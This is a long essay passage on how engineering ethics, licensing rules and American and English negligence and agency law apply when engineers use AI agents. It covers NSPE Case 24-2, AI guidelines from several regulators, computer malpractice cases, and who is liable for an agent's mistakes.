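It is therefore unclear whether a thorough check would have made it acceptable to seal the plans. The test in Case 90-6 suggests that it would, but NSPE's position statement and the state board's position in the ASCE case suggest that it would not. An engineer who only reads an agent's work carefully before sealing it is relying on the more lenient view in Case 90-6.

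### Is an AI agent like an engineering intern?

In Case 24-2 the ethics board compared using AI to directing an engineering intern. It did not set the argument out formally, but the argument seems to run like this:

1. An engineer may seal work that an intern drafted if the engineer set guidelines and constraints, challenged the intern's recommendations, understood the results and was satisfied that they met professional standards.
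2. These steps are what make it acceptable, and nothing else about the intern matters much.
3. An engineer can take the same steps with an AI program.
4. So an engineer may seal work that an AI program drafted, on the same conditions.

Premise 1 is fairly safe, since it describes how many engineering firms work and fits Case 90-6.

Premise 2 is more doubtful, because supervisors rely on qualities in interns that they rarely think about. "Engineer Intern" is a formal status under the North Carolina Administrative Code, whose *Application Procedure* requires applicants to first pass an examination in the fundamentals of engineering and to name three people who know their work and character, including a licensed engineer. An AI model may be able to pass the same examination. But people who pass also tend to have untested abilities, such as noticing that a drawing looks odd, and it isn't safe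 to assume the same of a model. An intern also has a career to lose, which is a good reason to speak up when unsure about a safety feature.

Agents cause the most difficulty for premise 3. A supervising engineer was once a junior and has a good idea of what juniors get wrong. Clumsy writing or an untidy drawing can also be a sign that the work was too hard for an intern. AI output can be polished but wrong, so such signs are less useful. However, engineers can learn how a tool fails by testing it, and thousands of people may be using the same tool and sharing what they find, which is never true of an intern. This knowledge may go out of date when the developer changes the model.

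An engineer can ask an intern why a pipe is 200 mm wide and learn something from a hesitant answer. An agent will also answer, often well, but its explanation may not match how it arrived at the figure. The agent's log of the files it opened and the calculations it ran is better evidence, and may be more complete than an intern's memory. An intern should also remember a correction months later, while an agent may repeat the mistake on the next job unless somebody has added the correction to its instructions. The ethics board said that responsible charge involves mentorship and professional development, which AI cannot replicate.

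The biggest difference is timing. An intern might take two weeks to size the pipes, so the engineer has many chances to look at the half-finished model and ask about it. Some rules assume this pace. The State of Georgia requires engineers to interact daily with the unlicensed people who prepare plans for them. But an agent could do all of the work overnight, so an engineer could speak to it every day and still see none of the work in progress. The engineer can then supervise "throughout the development of the work" only by planning for it, for instance by having the agent stop after it proposes the pipe sizes and before it works on the drawings.

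An agent that stops in this way may be easier to supervise than an intern. The engineer can ask it to rerun the model with higher demand, or to produce three alternative layouts, and have the results in minutes. So premise 3 holds only for some set-ups. The intern comparison works best as a minimum, which fits the ethics board's statement that AI-generated technical work needs "at least" as much scrutiny as human work.

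It is also unclear whether the word "others" includes AI agents. North Carolina's rule applies when an engineer delegates tasks "to others", and NSPE lets "others" make engineering decisions under the engineer's control. If the word covers only people, an agent may propose a pipe size but the engineer has to decide on it. That reading seems sensible, and it need not require the engineer to approve hundreds of pipes one by one. The engineer could decide on the criteria that determine the sizes and then check that the agent applied them.

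### What regulators and societies have said since

In 2025, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI, which urges licensing boards to develop their own guidelines or rules. So far, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors has only sent the statement to licensees for their "awareness and consideration", enclosed with the letter *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (January 2026). The board reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, but said it had not adopted the statement into Idaho law or rule.

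The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (NCBELS) acted sooner, approving its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. The guidelines apply the state's existing responsible-charge rule to AI.

Outside the United States, the British Institution of Civil Engineers changed its code (first adopted as ICE, 2004) on 24 March 2026, and several of the code's guidance notes now mention AI. In Canada, Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), which licenses engineers in the province, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May.

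| | NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | NCBELS guidelines | ICE code | PEGNL guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | No, unless a state adopts it | Not a rule in itself, but it interprets one that binds all licensees | Yes, for ICE members | Not a rule in itself, but ignoring it could lead to discipline |
| Responsibility | Licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions | Licensees keep complete responsibility, however much the AI did | Members cannot delegate accountability to AI | Members stay fully responsible and cannot use the software as a defence |
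| Competence | No using AI to practise outside one's competence | No using AI on projects where the licensee lacks established competence | Members who interpret AI data must understand the tools' limits and risks | Members must review a tool's documentation and judge whether it suits the task |
| Checking | Independent checks before anyone implements the output | Review of work in progress and the final product, plus the ability to reproduce the output without AI | Particular attention to supervised work that AI has aided | Tests on problems with known answers, plus independent verification of outputs |
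| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, processing methods, tool assessments and validation | Nothing specific to AI | Tool and version, its role, sources and validation steps |
| Disclosure to clients | No specific duty | No specific duty | Members must disclose the level of their AI use | Required where AI materially influences the work |

All four put responsibility on the engineer, and none deals specifically with agents. Only North Carolina's guidelines clearly require the engineer to review work while the AI is still producing it. An engineer could meet most of the other requirements by checking the finished work carefully, although in the United States the general law on responsible charge would still apply.

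The duty to be able to reproduce AI output is also specific to North Carolina, and it could be very demanding. NCBELS says the licensee must be capable of reproducing the output independently of any AI program, which leaves ordinary engineering software available. The engineer with the resized pipes could enter the agent's sizes in the hydraulic model and rerun it. The requirement is less clear if the agent tried 10,000 layouts and picked the cheapest, because the engineer could confirm that the chosen layout works without being able to repeat the search. A sensible board would probably accept that, since safety depends on the layout and not on how the agent found it.

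PEGNL's guideline gives the most practical advice on language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents. It acknowledges that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of these tools and often cannot learn what data went into them. To compensate, engineers must review the output more closely and show that the vendor is reputable and the tool suits the job. If somebody complains, PEGNL's complaints committee will look for this evidence. Firms' duties include setting approved tools and workflows and auditing their AI systems. One weakness of the guideline is that it lets members verify output by "traditional methods or professional judgment", and a hurried engineer could describe a quick read as professional judgment.

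Only ICE requires members to have a reason to use AI at all. Any use must be justified, proportionate to the risk and in the public interest, with clear benefits over other methods. The six main rules do not mention AI; only the guidance notes and glossary do. But members must follow the notes as far as they can, and departing from them is likely to breach a rule. ICE says the code covers every member regardless of grade, role or location, so an American engineer who belongs to ICE must comply with it as well as state law.

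### Whether engineers have to tell the client

The discussion and conclusion in Case 24-2 differ on disclosure of AI use. In the discussion, the ethics board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both the report and the plans, and that this warranted disclosure under section III.9 of NSPE's code, which requires engineers to give credit for engineering work to those who deserve it. In the conclusion, the board found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose, because AI was similar to other design software.

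The ethics board's two statements on disclosure can't both be right as they stand, because they give different answers to its early question of whether AI was a new tool or "something more". If AI is like other software, the engineer owes it no credit, just as nobody credits a spreadsheet. If it is more like a contributor, section III.9 seems to require disclosure and the conclusion is wrong.

The full opinion relies on Case 83-3 for the duty to acknowledge others' contributions, but NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the magazine version, cites Case 98-3. The magazine citation looks like a mistake, because Case 98-3 is the CD-ROM case and concerns competence.

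ICE requires its members to disclose the level of their AI use, which is the opposite of NSPE's conclusion. The requirement appears in a note on plagiarism, so its purpose seems to be honesty about authorship. It sets no threshold and does not specify whom to tell. Read literally, it might cover an engineer who let an AI tool correct the spelling in a site report. PEGNL's version is easier to apply because it covers only AI that materially influences the work and names clients, regulators and other stakeholders as the people to tell.

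The best argument against a duty to disclose is that the client already knows from the seal who is responsible for the work. Clients don't expect a list of the programs an engineer used, and some might wrongly read a note about AI as a sign that the engineer was less sure of the result. AI is also becoming part of ordinary design software, which will make it hard to know what to list.

Even so, PEGNL's rule seems better than NSPE's. A client or plan reviewer who knows that an agent chose the pipe sizes can look for errors they wouldn't expect from a person. In Case 24-2, the ethics board itself thought that telling Client W early could have prevented misunderstandings. The two rules may also differ little in practice. NSPE's code requires the client's consent before an engineer reveals confidential information, so an engineer who wants to put client data into an outside AI service will usually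 have to mention the AI anyway.

### Discipline so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a licensing board disciplining an engineer over work an AI produced. Such a case may exist in a board's files, since some boards keep investigations confidential. North Carolina, for example, does so until it issues a citation to the licensee.

Boards' own accounts suggest that their main worry about AI is fraud. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation for the North Carolina board, counted 164 cases in the 2025 financial year. It covered the AI guidelines at length, but the only misuse it reported was people using AI to create fraudulent documents. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) listed 96 motions for the council's August meeting, and none had AI in its title. Many boards had reported more cases of suspected sealing fraud, in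 which customers of online freelance sites receive work with fake or stolen seals. A committee that reviewed the model rule on seals put off changing it until someone works out what further security measures are needed.

Courts and tribunals have already suspended lawyers over their use of AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) imposed a six-month suspension to match one from a federal appeals court. In Canada, Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*, covered what may be the country's first suspension of a lawyer partly over AI use. All three lawyers had also been dishonest about their conduct. Engineers who take NSPE's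 conclusion to mean that they need not disclose AI use should still not deny it when a client asks.

Part of the difference is probably that a lawyer's mistakes are easier to find. An opponent can discover in minutes that a court case was invented, while an undersized pipe may go unnoticed for years. When someone finds a bad design, the board may not need to ask whether AI was involved. In April 2026, Florida's engineering board filed an order against an engineer charged with negligence for sealing materially deficient designs for a fire alarm system (FBPE, 2026). The engineer had to pay costs of $3,671.60, take an ethics course, complete a study guide on the state's engineering law and submit later fire alarm projects for review. The same charge would apply to an engineer who sealed an agent's deficient drawings, and the published order might never mention the agent.

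Boards can also act against an engineer who lends out a seal without doing any of the work. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes a case in the US Virgin Islands in which an engineer let his seal appear on land surveys. He testified that he was not involved in the surveys and had never visited the properties. The man who used the seal in his standard drawings said that "everyone does it". An engineer who seals whatever an AI agent produces overnight has done slightly more, because they at least set the task. Under North Carolina's rule, they would have to produce records showing the extent of their involvement.

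## Whether software engineers owe a professional's standard of care

Licensing boards use responsible charge as their test, while courts in negligence cases compare the engineer's conduct with a standard of care. For doctors and lawyers, that standard is the profession's own practice. American courts have mostly refused to treat software engineers the same way, so an engineer who delegates work to an AI agent will usually face the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

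### Ordinary care and professional care

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, explains how a professional's standard of care differs from ordinary reasonable care in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM. If a buyer sues a home inspector for missing a serious fault, the jury decides whether the inspector took reasonable care. It can consider what inspectors usually do, but it may still find the industry's standard checklist inadequate. If a patient sues a doctor, the jury may consider only whether the doctor followed practices that peers in the field accept.

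Section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts requires people who practise a profession or trade, including doctors, electricians and pilots, to use the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have, unless they claim to have more or less. The Restatement is an influential summary of American law, but it is binding only where a court has adopted it. Section 299A sets a level of skill, which is different from making the profession's customs decisive. Courts call both a "professional standard", which makes some of the cases hard to compare.

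English law relies more openly on professional opinion. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a patient given electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant suffered fractures. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors disagree. In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge can reject such an opinion in the rare case where it has no logical basis.

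Suppose most engineers at water utilities let agents migrate databases overnight and check nothing until the next day, and one migration causes a flood. Under the ordinary standard of care, the flooded neighbours could argue that the whole trade is careless, and a jury might agree. If professional custom set the standard, the engineer would have a strong defence once experts confirmed the practice. Even a minority practice might be enough, because malpractice law accepts minority schools of thought, as Choi (2024) notes in *AI Malpractice*. An English judge could still consider whether the practice made sense.

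Custom can also count against the engineer. If most engineers rehearse a migration on a copy of the database and this one did not, the neighbours would have a strong case even if a jury of non-specialists thought a rehearsal excessive.

It is common but misleading to call the professional standard of care higher than the ordinary one. Kaner's *Computer Malpractice* (1996) describes professional standards as much higher and better documented than ordinary ones. Choi argues that they are neither higher nor lower, since a profession may expect more than a jury would on some points and less on others. Choi's account seems right where custom decides the case, but Kaner's fits better where "professional" only means that the defendant must show a specialist's skill.

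Licensed engineers are already held to the standard of professional practice, though *Computerized Engineers* (1988) noted that computers might be changing what counts as reasonable. According to Choi, however, some courts have second-guessed expert opinion about engineers and architects and applied a standard of ordinary care instead.

### "Computer malpractice" in American courts

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Kaner, a lawyer with a background in software quality, counted between one and five successful computer malpractice cases in the United States by 2000, depending on the definition.

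The first important case was *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. A salesman for National Cash Register (NCR) learned how Chatlos, a maker of telecommunications equipment, ran its business, then recommended a computer that was supposed to handle six functions, including payroll, orders and inventory. After more than a year of programming, only payroll worked. One fault was that deleting a part from the inventory also deleted other parts stored in the same section of the disc.

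The court found NCR liable for breach of contract. But in a footnote that Kaner quotes, it declined to create a new tort of computer malpractice. It reasoned that technical complexity and importance to business do not by themselves justify greater liability.

The Indiana Court of Appeals was more receptive in *Data Processing Services, Inc. v. L.H. Smith Oil Corp* (1986). A firm had agreed to write an accounting system for an oil company, but it lacked the necessary skill and knew it. The court compared the oil company to a client seeking a lawyer's advice, and held that programmers implicitly promise the skill and diligence of well-informed members of their trade. Kaner calls this the one clear success for computer malpractice. However, the promise came from the contract, so the decision does little for someone who had no contract with the programmer, such as a neighbour whose property was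 flooded.

In *Diversified Graphics, Ltd. v. Groves* (1989), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a professional standard of care in negligence. A clothing manufacturer that knew little about computers had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it obtain a "turnkey" system, one that would work without programmers or much training. The system it got was hard to use and did not meet its needs. The jury found the firm 55% at fault for a $150,000 loss, which made the award $82,500. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the client had paid for the firm's superior knowledge of computer systems.

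The case that later writers cite most against computer malpractice is *Hospital Computer Systems, Inc. v. Staten Island Hosp.* (1992). A hospital was paying over $20,000 a month for a billing and accounting system that never worked properly. It claimed that computer consultants were professionals in the same sense as doctors and engineers. The federal court in New Jersey, applying New York law, disagreed. New York's definition of a profession included:

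- extensive formal training;
- a licence to practise;
- a code of ethics well above the standards of the marketplace;
- a system of discipline for breaking that code;
- a duty to put social responsibility before money.

The court held that computer consultants did not meet these requirements and dismissed the malpractice claim, though parts of the hospital's contract claim survived.

Choi writes that every court to consider the question has refused to recognise software developers as professionals. This is a fair description of the general trend, but slightly too strong given the Indiana case. *Diversified Graphics* is also an exception, although the defendant there was an accounting firm advising on a purchase. Primerus' *IT/Computer Malpractice* also reports that attempts to impose a professional standard on the industry have generally failed, citing a Michigan law firm's 2012 case against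 the company that managed its website.

Some more recent court decisions have dismissed negligence claims without deciding whether software work is a profession. IBM estimated that it could replace a retailer's core business software in 17 months for about $9.2 million, but the project exceeded both estimates and the new software had defects. In *PC Connection, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire dismissed a claim for "negligence or professional negligence" because the retailer had not shown any duty independent of the contract. The court let the contract claim proceed, and the contract promised work that met the standards of large international IT consultancies. Customers can therefore bargain for a professional standard that tort law does not give them. A New Jersey federal judge rejected an online retailer's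 negligence claim over a data breach on similar grounds, Law360 reported in *Judge* (2024).

Software engineers can still face ordinary negligence claims. Kaner describes a 1991 case in which an employee of the computer company Wang corrupted a clinic's last backup disk while using it in an attempted repair. The clinic lost five years of medical and accounting data. The court found no proof of gross negligence but let an ordinary negligence claim continue. An engineer who lets an AI agent overwrite the only backup makes much the same mistake.

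The standard may also depend on what the software is for. Kaner argues that someone who claims to be a professional engineer and does bad engineering can face an engineering malpractice claim, licensed or not, and that a company offering engineering services through its program could face one too. Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, points out that AI is replacing professionals who already face this liability. A firm that sells pipe designs made by an AI agent might therefore have to meet an engineer's standard, even if a firm that only moves a database does not.

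The question causes less difficulty in England. SCL's *Duty to Advise and Warn* describes a consultant that recommended an inadequate computer system and accepted that it owed the buyer reasonable skill and care. Lavy and Shirazi's *Computer Consultants* is a chapter in an English work on professional negligence, which suggests that lawyers there see nothing odd in treating computer consultants as professionals.

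### Why most software engineers have no licence

New York's list includes a licence, and few American software engineers hold one. Most states exempt at least some engineers from licensing if they work on their employer's products or systems. The usual justification is that the employer is responsible for the result. Licensing mainly affects engineers who offer services to the public or have to seal documents, and software rarely needs a seal.

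Texas began to license software engineers as a separate discipline in 1998. ACM's Council opposed the idea the following year. ACM argued that knowledge in the field was too immature, that a licence would give false assurance of competence, and that a system designed around civil engineering would exclude many of the best software engineers.

NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, offered a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it after April 2019. Only 81 candidates had taken it. The low turnout shows that voluntary licensing had little appeal to people who could do the same work without it. Since hardly anyone had to take the exam, the turnout is not evidence that licensing would fail to improve safety.

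NSPE, the society for licensed engineers, wants licensure standards to apply more widely. Its *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) covered people who "design, develop, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety, and the current statement adds those who "deploy" them. Under that wording, the engineer who connected an agent to the alarm database should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. NSPE argues that licensing ensures qualifications, experience and accountability, and that the rest of the technical team should meet the same ethical standards.

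There is a good case for licensing software engineers who work on a water utility's systems. The state requires a licensed engineer to seal the plans for a pumping station, but someone without a license can disable the station's alarm. A licensed engineer would also risk their license by giving in to a manager who wants a software migration finished by morning.

The first argument against licensing is ACM's objection about immature knowledge, which applies more strongly to agents than it did to software in 1999. An exam on supervising agents would need settled answers about how much access to give them and what to check, and those answers might change before the next exam. NSPE's wording is also very broad. "Oversee" could include a control-room operator who watches an AI display, and requiring everyone involved to hold a licence might leave utilities short of staff. NSPE also has an interest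 in the outcome, since its members hold the licence it wants to extend.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The state could require one licensed engineer to have responsible charge of any change to a safety system, without requiring licences for the rest of the team. That engineer would still need to understand software, which a civil engineering licence does not guarantee.

### Choi's argument for treating software as a profession

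Choi thinks the computing profession has approached the problem the wrong way round by collecting the marks of a profession and hoping that courts would then recognise it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training, licences and codes do not explain why the law treats some occupations differently. Courts took the list from early sociologists, and many occupations that meet it remain excluded.
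2. Professional custom should replace ordinary care when practitioners must use judgement because the science is uncertain, when bad outcomes are inevitable as a result, and when society needs the service anyway.
3. Software development meets these conditions. Complex software has undetected faults even after careful design and testing, and society depends on it.
4. Courts should therefore judge software developers by professional custom.
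5. Once custom decides cases, a code of ethics can shape legal duties, provided it reflects and guides what practitioners actually do.
6. Legal recognition should therefore come first, and a code with real influence would follow.

Premise 1 has some historical support. Choi notes that medicine and law had little prestige when courts first developed malpractice rules, so those rules can't have been a reward for high standards. But the list remains part of the law. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defends the list on the ground that clients of professionals face special risks that contracts cannot control well. Choi may be right that this reasoning is circular, but a New York judge must still follow New York's definition.

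Premise 2 is attractive mainly because it protects people from hindsight. Once an error is known, almost any code can look careless. Fathom, an AI policy group, raises a similar worry about jurors who must decide whether an AI company's choice of safety tests was reasonable ten years earlier. One objection is that deference to custom lets a profession set its own rules, and its members may be reluctant to testify against one another. Choi acknowledges this danger of a "conspiracy of silence" and cites legal scholars who want to abandon the special rule, including one who argues that courts are gradually moving towards ordinary care even for doctors.

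Premise 3 is true of only some software work. Experts can reasonably disagree about how to structure a large system, but they would not disagree about whether to keep a backup before migrating an alarm database or confirm afterwards that every pumping station still has a threshold. Choi excludes electricians and plumbers from professional status because their best practices are so uniform that it is fairly clear what they should have done. By that reasoning, the water-utility engineer's mistake looks more like a plumber's than a surgeon's, so ordinary care seems to be a suitable standard.

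Agents create another problem for step 4. So few programmers use AI to run live systems that experts on either side might be describing little more than their own habits. A custom that forms quickly under commercial pressure may also be careless, and step 4 would then protect everyone who followed it.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi is more hesitant about people who build AI models. *AI Malpractice* argues that AI services were not yet essential to society and that experts may come to agree on how to build models well. It therefore recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for now. Later, ordinary care would apply where experts agreed, and professional custom would apply where they did not. The claim that AI is not essential is weaker than it was in 2024, because many programmers now work with agents. The article also focuses on building models and says much less about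 delegating work to them.

Courts may also bypass the argument by treating software as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a court refused to dismiss a strict liability claim that a chatbot was a defectively designed product. That approach could greatly affect an agent's developer, but it would not settle how carefully the utility's engineer should have used the agent.

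McNamara and colleagues found that reading the ACM Code made no significant difference to developers' decisions. Steps 5 and 6 may offer a way to change this, because developers might pay more attention to a code that could decide a lawsuit. But a code could do so only if it matched real practice, so courts would give little weight to a demand for "extraordinary care" until developers took such care.

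### How a code of ethics gets into a trial

A lawyer can offer a professional society's code as evidence of what competent practitioners do, usually with an expert witness to explain how it applies. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. The code is not law, and breaking it does not automatically make anyone negligent.

*Diversified Graphics* shows how this can work. Ernst & Whinney complained that the client's expert had never properly stated the professional standard, and the Eighth Circuit agreed that much of the testimony was only personal opinion. Written standards helped to establish what the profession required. The firm's own guidelines included standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which required "due professional care", competence in the subject, and adequate planning, supervision and control. Those requirements are as general as anything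 in the ACM Code. Other evidence about turnkey systems supplied the detail, such as the need to test a new system by running it in parallel with the old one.

The neighbours' lawyer could use the Software Engineering Code in the same way. Its clause on adequate testing would supply the general duty, and a database expert would explain that competent engineers compare the old and new records before relying on a new server. This would work even if the engineer belonged to neither ACM nor IEEE, because the code would be evidence of good practice, not a binding rule. The code would carry more weight if the utility had adopted it, as Ernst & Whinney had adopted the accountants' standards.

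The engineer's lawyer could reply that the code of ethics states ideals and that most programmers do not follow it in practice. This reply would be strongest if professional custom decided the case. Under the ordinary care standard, the jury could accept that programmers often skip the check the code calls for and still find that they should do it.

Choi says that codes have "little bite" in ordinary negligence, because ethical conduct is no defence if the jury finds it unreasonable. This argument is convincing when a defendant relies on a code, but less so when a plaintiff does, because the plaintiff can use the code to show that the profession already knew about the risk and recommended a precaution.

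Codes may also affect whether someone counts as a professional. Kaner reproduces a list of questions for lawyers trying to prove that a computer consultant is one. One question is whether the consultant belongs to a body with a code of ethics, such as ACM. An ACM member could in theory face a stricter claim than a colleague who never joined.

A lawyer suing a licensed engineer over pipes that an AI agent sized badly could cite more specific material, such as NSPE's opinion that a cursory review of AI-drafted plans was unethical. The state's rule on responsible charge would be stronger evidence because it binds the engineer.

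### When only data is lost

The neighbours suffered property damage when their homes flooded. If the agent's mistake destroys only data, the economic loss rule becomes relevant, which usually bars negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Suppose an outside contractor runs the migration. Its AI agent deletes the alarm thresholds and the only backup, but a colleague notices and no pump fails. The utility spends $200,000 sending crews to every station to work out the thresholds again. Whether it can sue the contractor for negligence depends largely on which state's law applies.

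A negligence claim against a software engineer would probably fail in New Hampshire. In *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020), an engineering firm paid a contractor $15,864 a year for IT support. A faulty disk controller corrupted some of the firm's data, which was permanently lost because the contractor had not backed it up properly. The firm estimated its losses in the millions but recovered $40,000. The contract excluded liability for lost data, and the Supreme Court of New Hampshire enforced that exclusion. It also rejected the firm's negligence claim, because any duty to back up the data came from the contract.

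The rule exists because businesses can decide between themselves who bears a financial risk, and a customer should not gain through a lawsuit what it did not bargain for. A contractor charging under $16,000 a year could hardly have priced in a loss of millions. But customers may have little power to change a supplier's standard terms, and they often can't tell whether anyone is making the backups.

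A Massachusetts court took a different view in February 2026. As Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports, attackers had deleted Calvary Design Team's data, and the company got it back only by paying a ransom. Calvary sued its data-centre consultant and its storage supplier. The judge held that a complete loss of data, even a temporary one, was tangible enough to count as property damage, and that a customer could sue for negligence in carrying out a contract. This early ruling let the claims proceed, but the judge warned that limits in the contracts might still reduce what Calvary could recover.

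The utility's case would be stronger than Calvary's in that its thresholds never came back, but weaker in that the agent deleted only part of the data. The judge's distinction between deleted data and data that merely lost value could also produce odd results. If an agent replaced the thresholds with wrong numbers, the contractor might argue that the utility still had its data, even though a wrong threshold can be more dangerous than a missing one because nobody notices it.

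New York makes an exception for work so important to the public that carelessness could be catastrophic. *GSPP 4575 State Rte. 69, LLC v Precision Solar Renewables LLC* (2026), from the Supreme Court, New York County, traces the exception to a case about a Manhattan skyscraper fire, in which an alarm company's employee failed to pass the alarm on to the fire department. A flood alarm closely resembles that fire alarm. But the exception does not cover purely financial injury, and the solar companies in *GSPP* lost on that ground because they claimed only repair costs and poor performance. The utility could probably use the exception if the missing alarm let one of its own stations flood, but not if it lost only the thresholds.

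Choi notes that malpractice is a "prominent exception" to the limits on suing for financial loss, and that contracts cannot waive malpractice claims. If courts treated the contractor as a professional, the utility might recover the full $200,000 despite a clause excluding lost data. But the exception is not reliable everywhere. In *GSPP*, the companies' professional malpractice claim failed for the same reason as their negligence claim.

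Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted its computers in July 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed on that basis, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports. Delta did not need a professional standard to argue that CrowdStrike had skipped such a basic check. But the judge also rejected Delta's arguments against applying the economic loss rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, and Delta's contract with CrowdStrike caps damages. Delta could therefore prove gross negligence and still recover only a small part of its loss.

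## Who answers in law for what an agent does

Once a court has settled the standard of care, it must also decide whose conduct to measure against it. When an AI agent makes a mistake that would be careless in a person, perhaps only the people involved can be at fault. Or perhaps whoever delegated the task should be liable for the mistake, as an employer is for an employee's, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

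Lawyers usually compare the agent to a tool, an employee or an independent contractor. In the water-utility story, the three comparisons lead to much the same result because the engineer was probably careless. The results differ if the engineer takes more care. Suppose the old records mix feet and metres, so the agent has to convert some of them. The engineer rehearses the migration on a copy, limits the agent's access, keeps a backup and checks a large sample of the new records by hand. The agent makes one conversion error, in a record outside the sample. The alarm at that station does not sound, and the same homes flood. A jury finds that the engineer and the manager both took reasonable care.

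### A program is not a legal agent

"Agent" has a technical meaning in law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines agency in section 1.01 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under that definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents.

An AI program does not fit the definition because it is not a legal person. Powell explains in an article on agency law and AI personhood that the Restatement treats programs as mere instrumentalities of the people who use them. According to its commentary, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as that of any other instrumentality, even if nobody anticipated it.

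That was written in 2006, and some scholars now want courts to go further without making AI a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Responsibility would still fall on people and companies.

### If the agent is a tool

People are liable for harm a tool causes only if they were careless in choosing or using it. Section 307 of the Restatement of Torts, quoted in *Harvey v. Corr*, makes it negligent to use an instrumentality, "whether a human being or thing", if the user knows or should know that it is unfit and creates an unreasonable risk. The *Harvey* court thought that anyone driving a thirteen-year-old vehicle on a public highway should have it inspected for mechanical defects at reasonable intervals. By the same reasoning, an engineer who had already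 seen an agent delete data unprompted could be negligent for using it on the alarm database at all.

In the original story, the neighbours would argue that the engineer gave the agent too much access and that the manager should not have approved it. If they proved this, the engineer and the manager would each be personally liable. The utility would be liable too, because employers answer for the torts of their human employees at work, and in practice the utility or its insurer would pay. (Many American water utilities are public bodies, and statutes may limit claims against them. Assume that none applies here.)

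In the careful version nobody at the utility was negligent, so the utility owes nothing. The neighbours could only sue the agent's developer.

### If the agent is an employee

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer is vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The employer is liable even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully. Someone is an employee if the employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work.

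On this comparison, the utility would pay even in the careful version if the court treated the agent's mistake as negligent. A court would probably find a person negligent for mixing up feet and metres on a flood alarm. The engineer would pay nothing, because a supervisor is not vicariously liable for a subordinate when both work for the same employer. A freelance programmer who did the job with an agent would be much worse off, because the freelancer would be the employer in the comparison and would owe the cost of the flood despite having done everything right.

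Courts would need to change the law to hold anyone vicariously liable for what an AI agent does. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered the point in a July 2026 statement on AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the taskforce's reasoning that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable and an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses AI. American law has the same obstacle, since an employer's vicarious liability depends on a tort by the employee.

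The argument for changing the law is that a utility pays when its database clerk makes a careless mistake, and should not avoid paying by replacing the clerk with an agent. The argument against is that a utility does not pay when a well-maintained pump breaks through nobody's fault, and software is a machine too. The clerk seems the better comparison for the migration, because the agent was making choices that a person would otherwise have made. The pump seems closer for an agent that only restarts a crashed server.

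### If the agent is an independent contractor

Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, under section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The exceptions matter more than the rule:

- **Careless selection.** Section 411 covers a hirer who fails to take reasonable care to find a competent contractor for work that is dangerous unless done skilfully.
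- **Careless supervision.** Section 414 covers a hirer who keeps control of part of the work and does not use that control with reasonable care.
- **Non-delegable duties.** Some duties stay with the hirer, who must pay for the contractor's negligence even after choosing and supervising the contractor well. Section 428, for instance, applies to a business that needs a public franchise for an activity involving an unreasonable risk to others.

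Claims for careless selection and supervision concern the hirer's own fault, so the neighbours must prove more than the agent's mistake. To show careless selection, they must prove that the utility knew or should have known that the agent was unfit for this job, and that the unfitness caused the flood. Evidence might include the developer's documentation, published accounts of similar failures and logs from earlier jobs. Section 7.05 of the Agency Restatement has a similar rule for a principal who is careless in selecting, training or supervising an agent. How closely the utility needed to watch the agent depends on the risks of the task.

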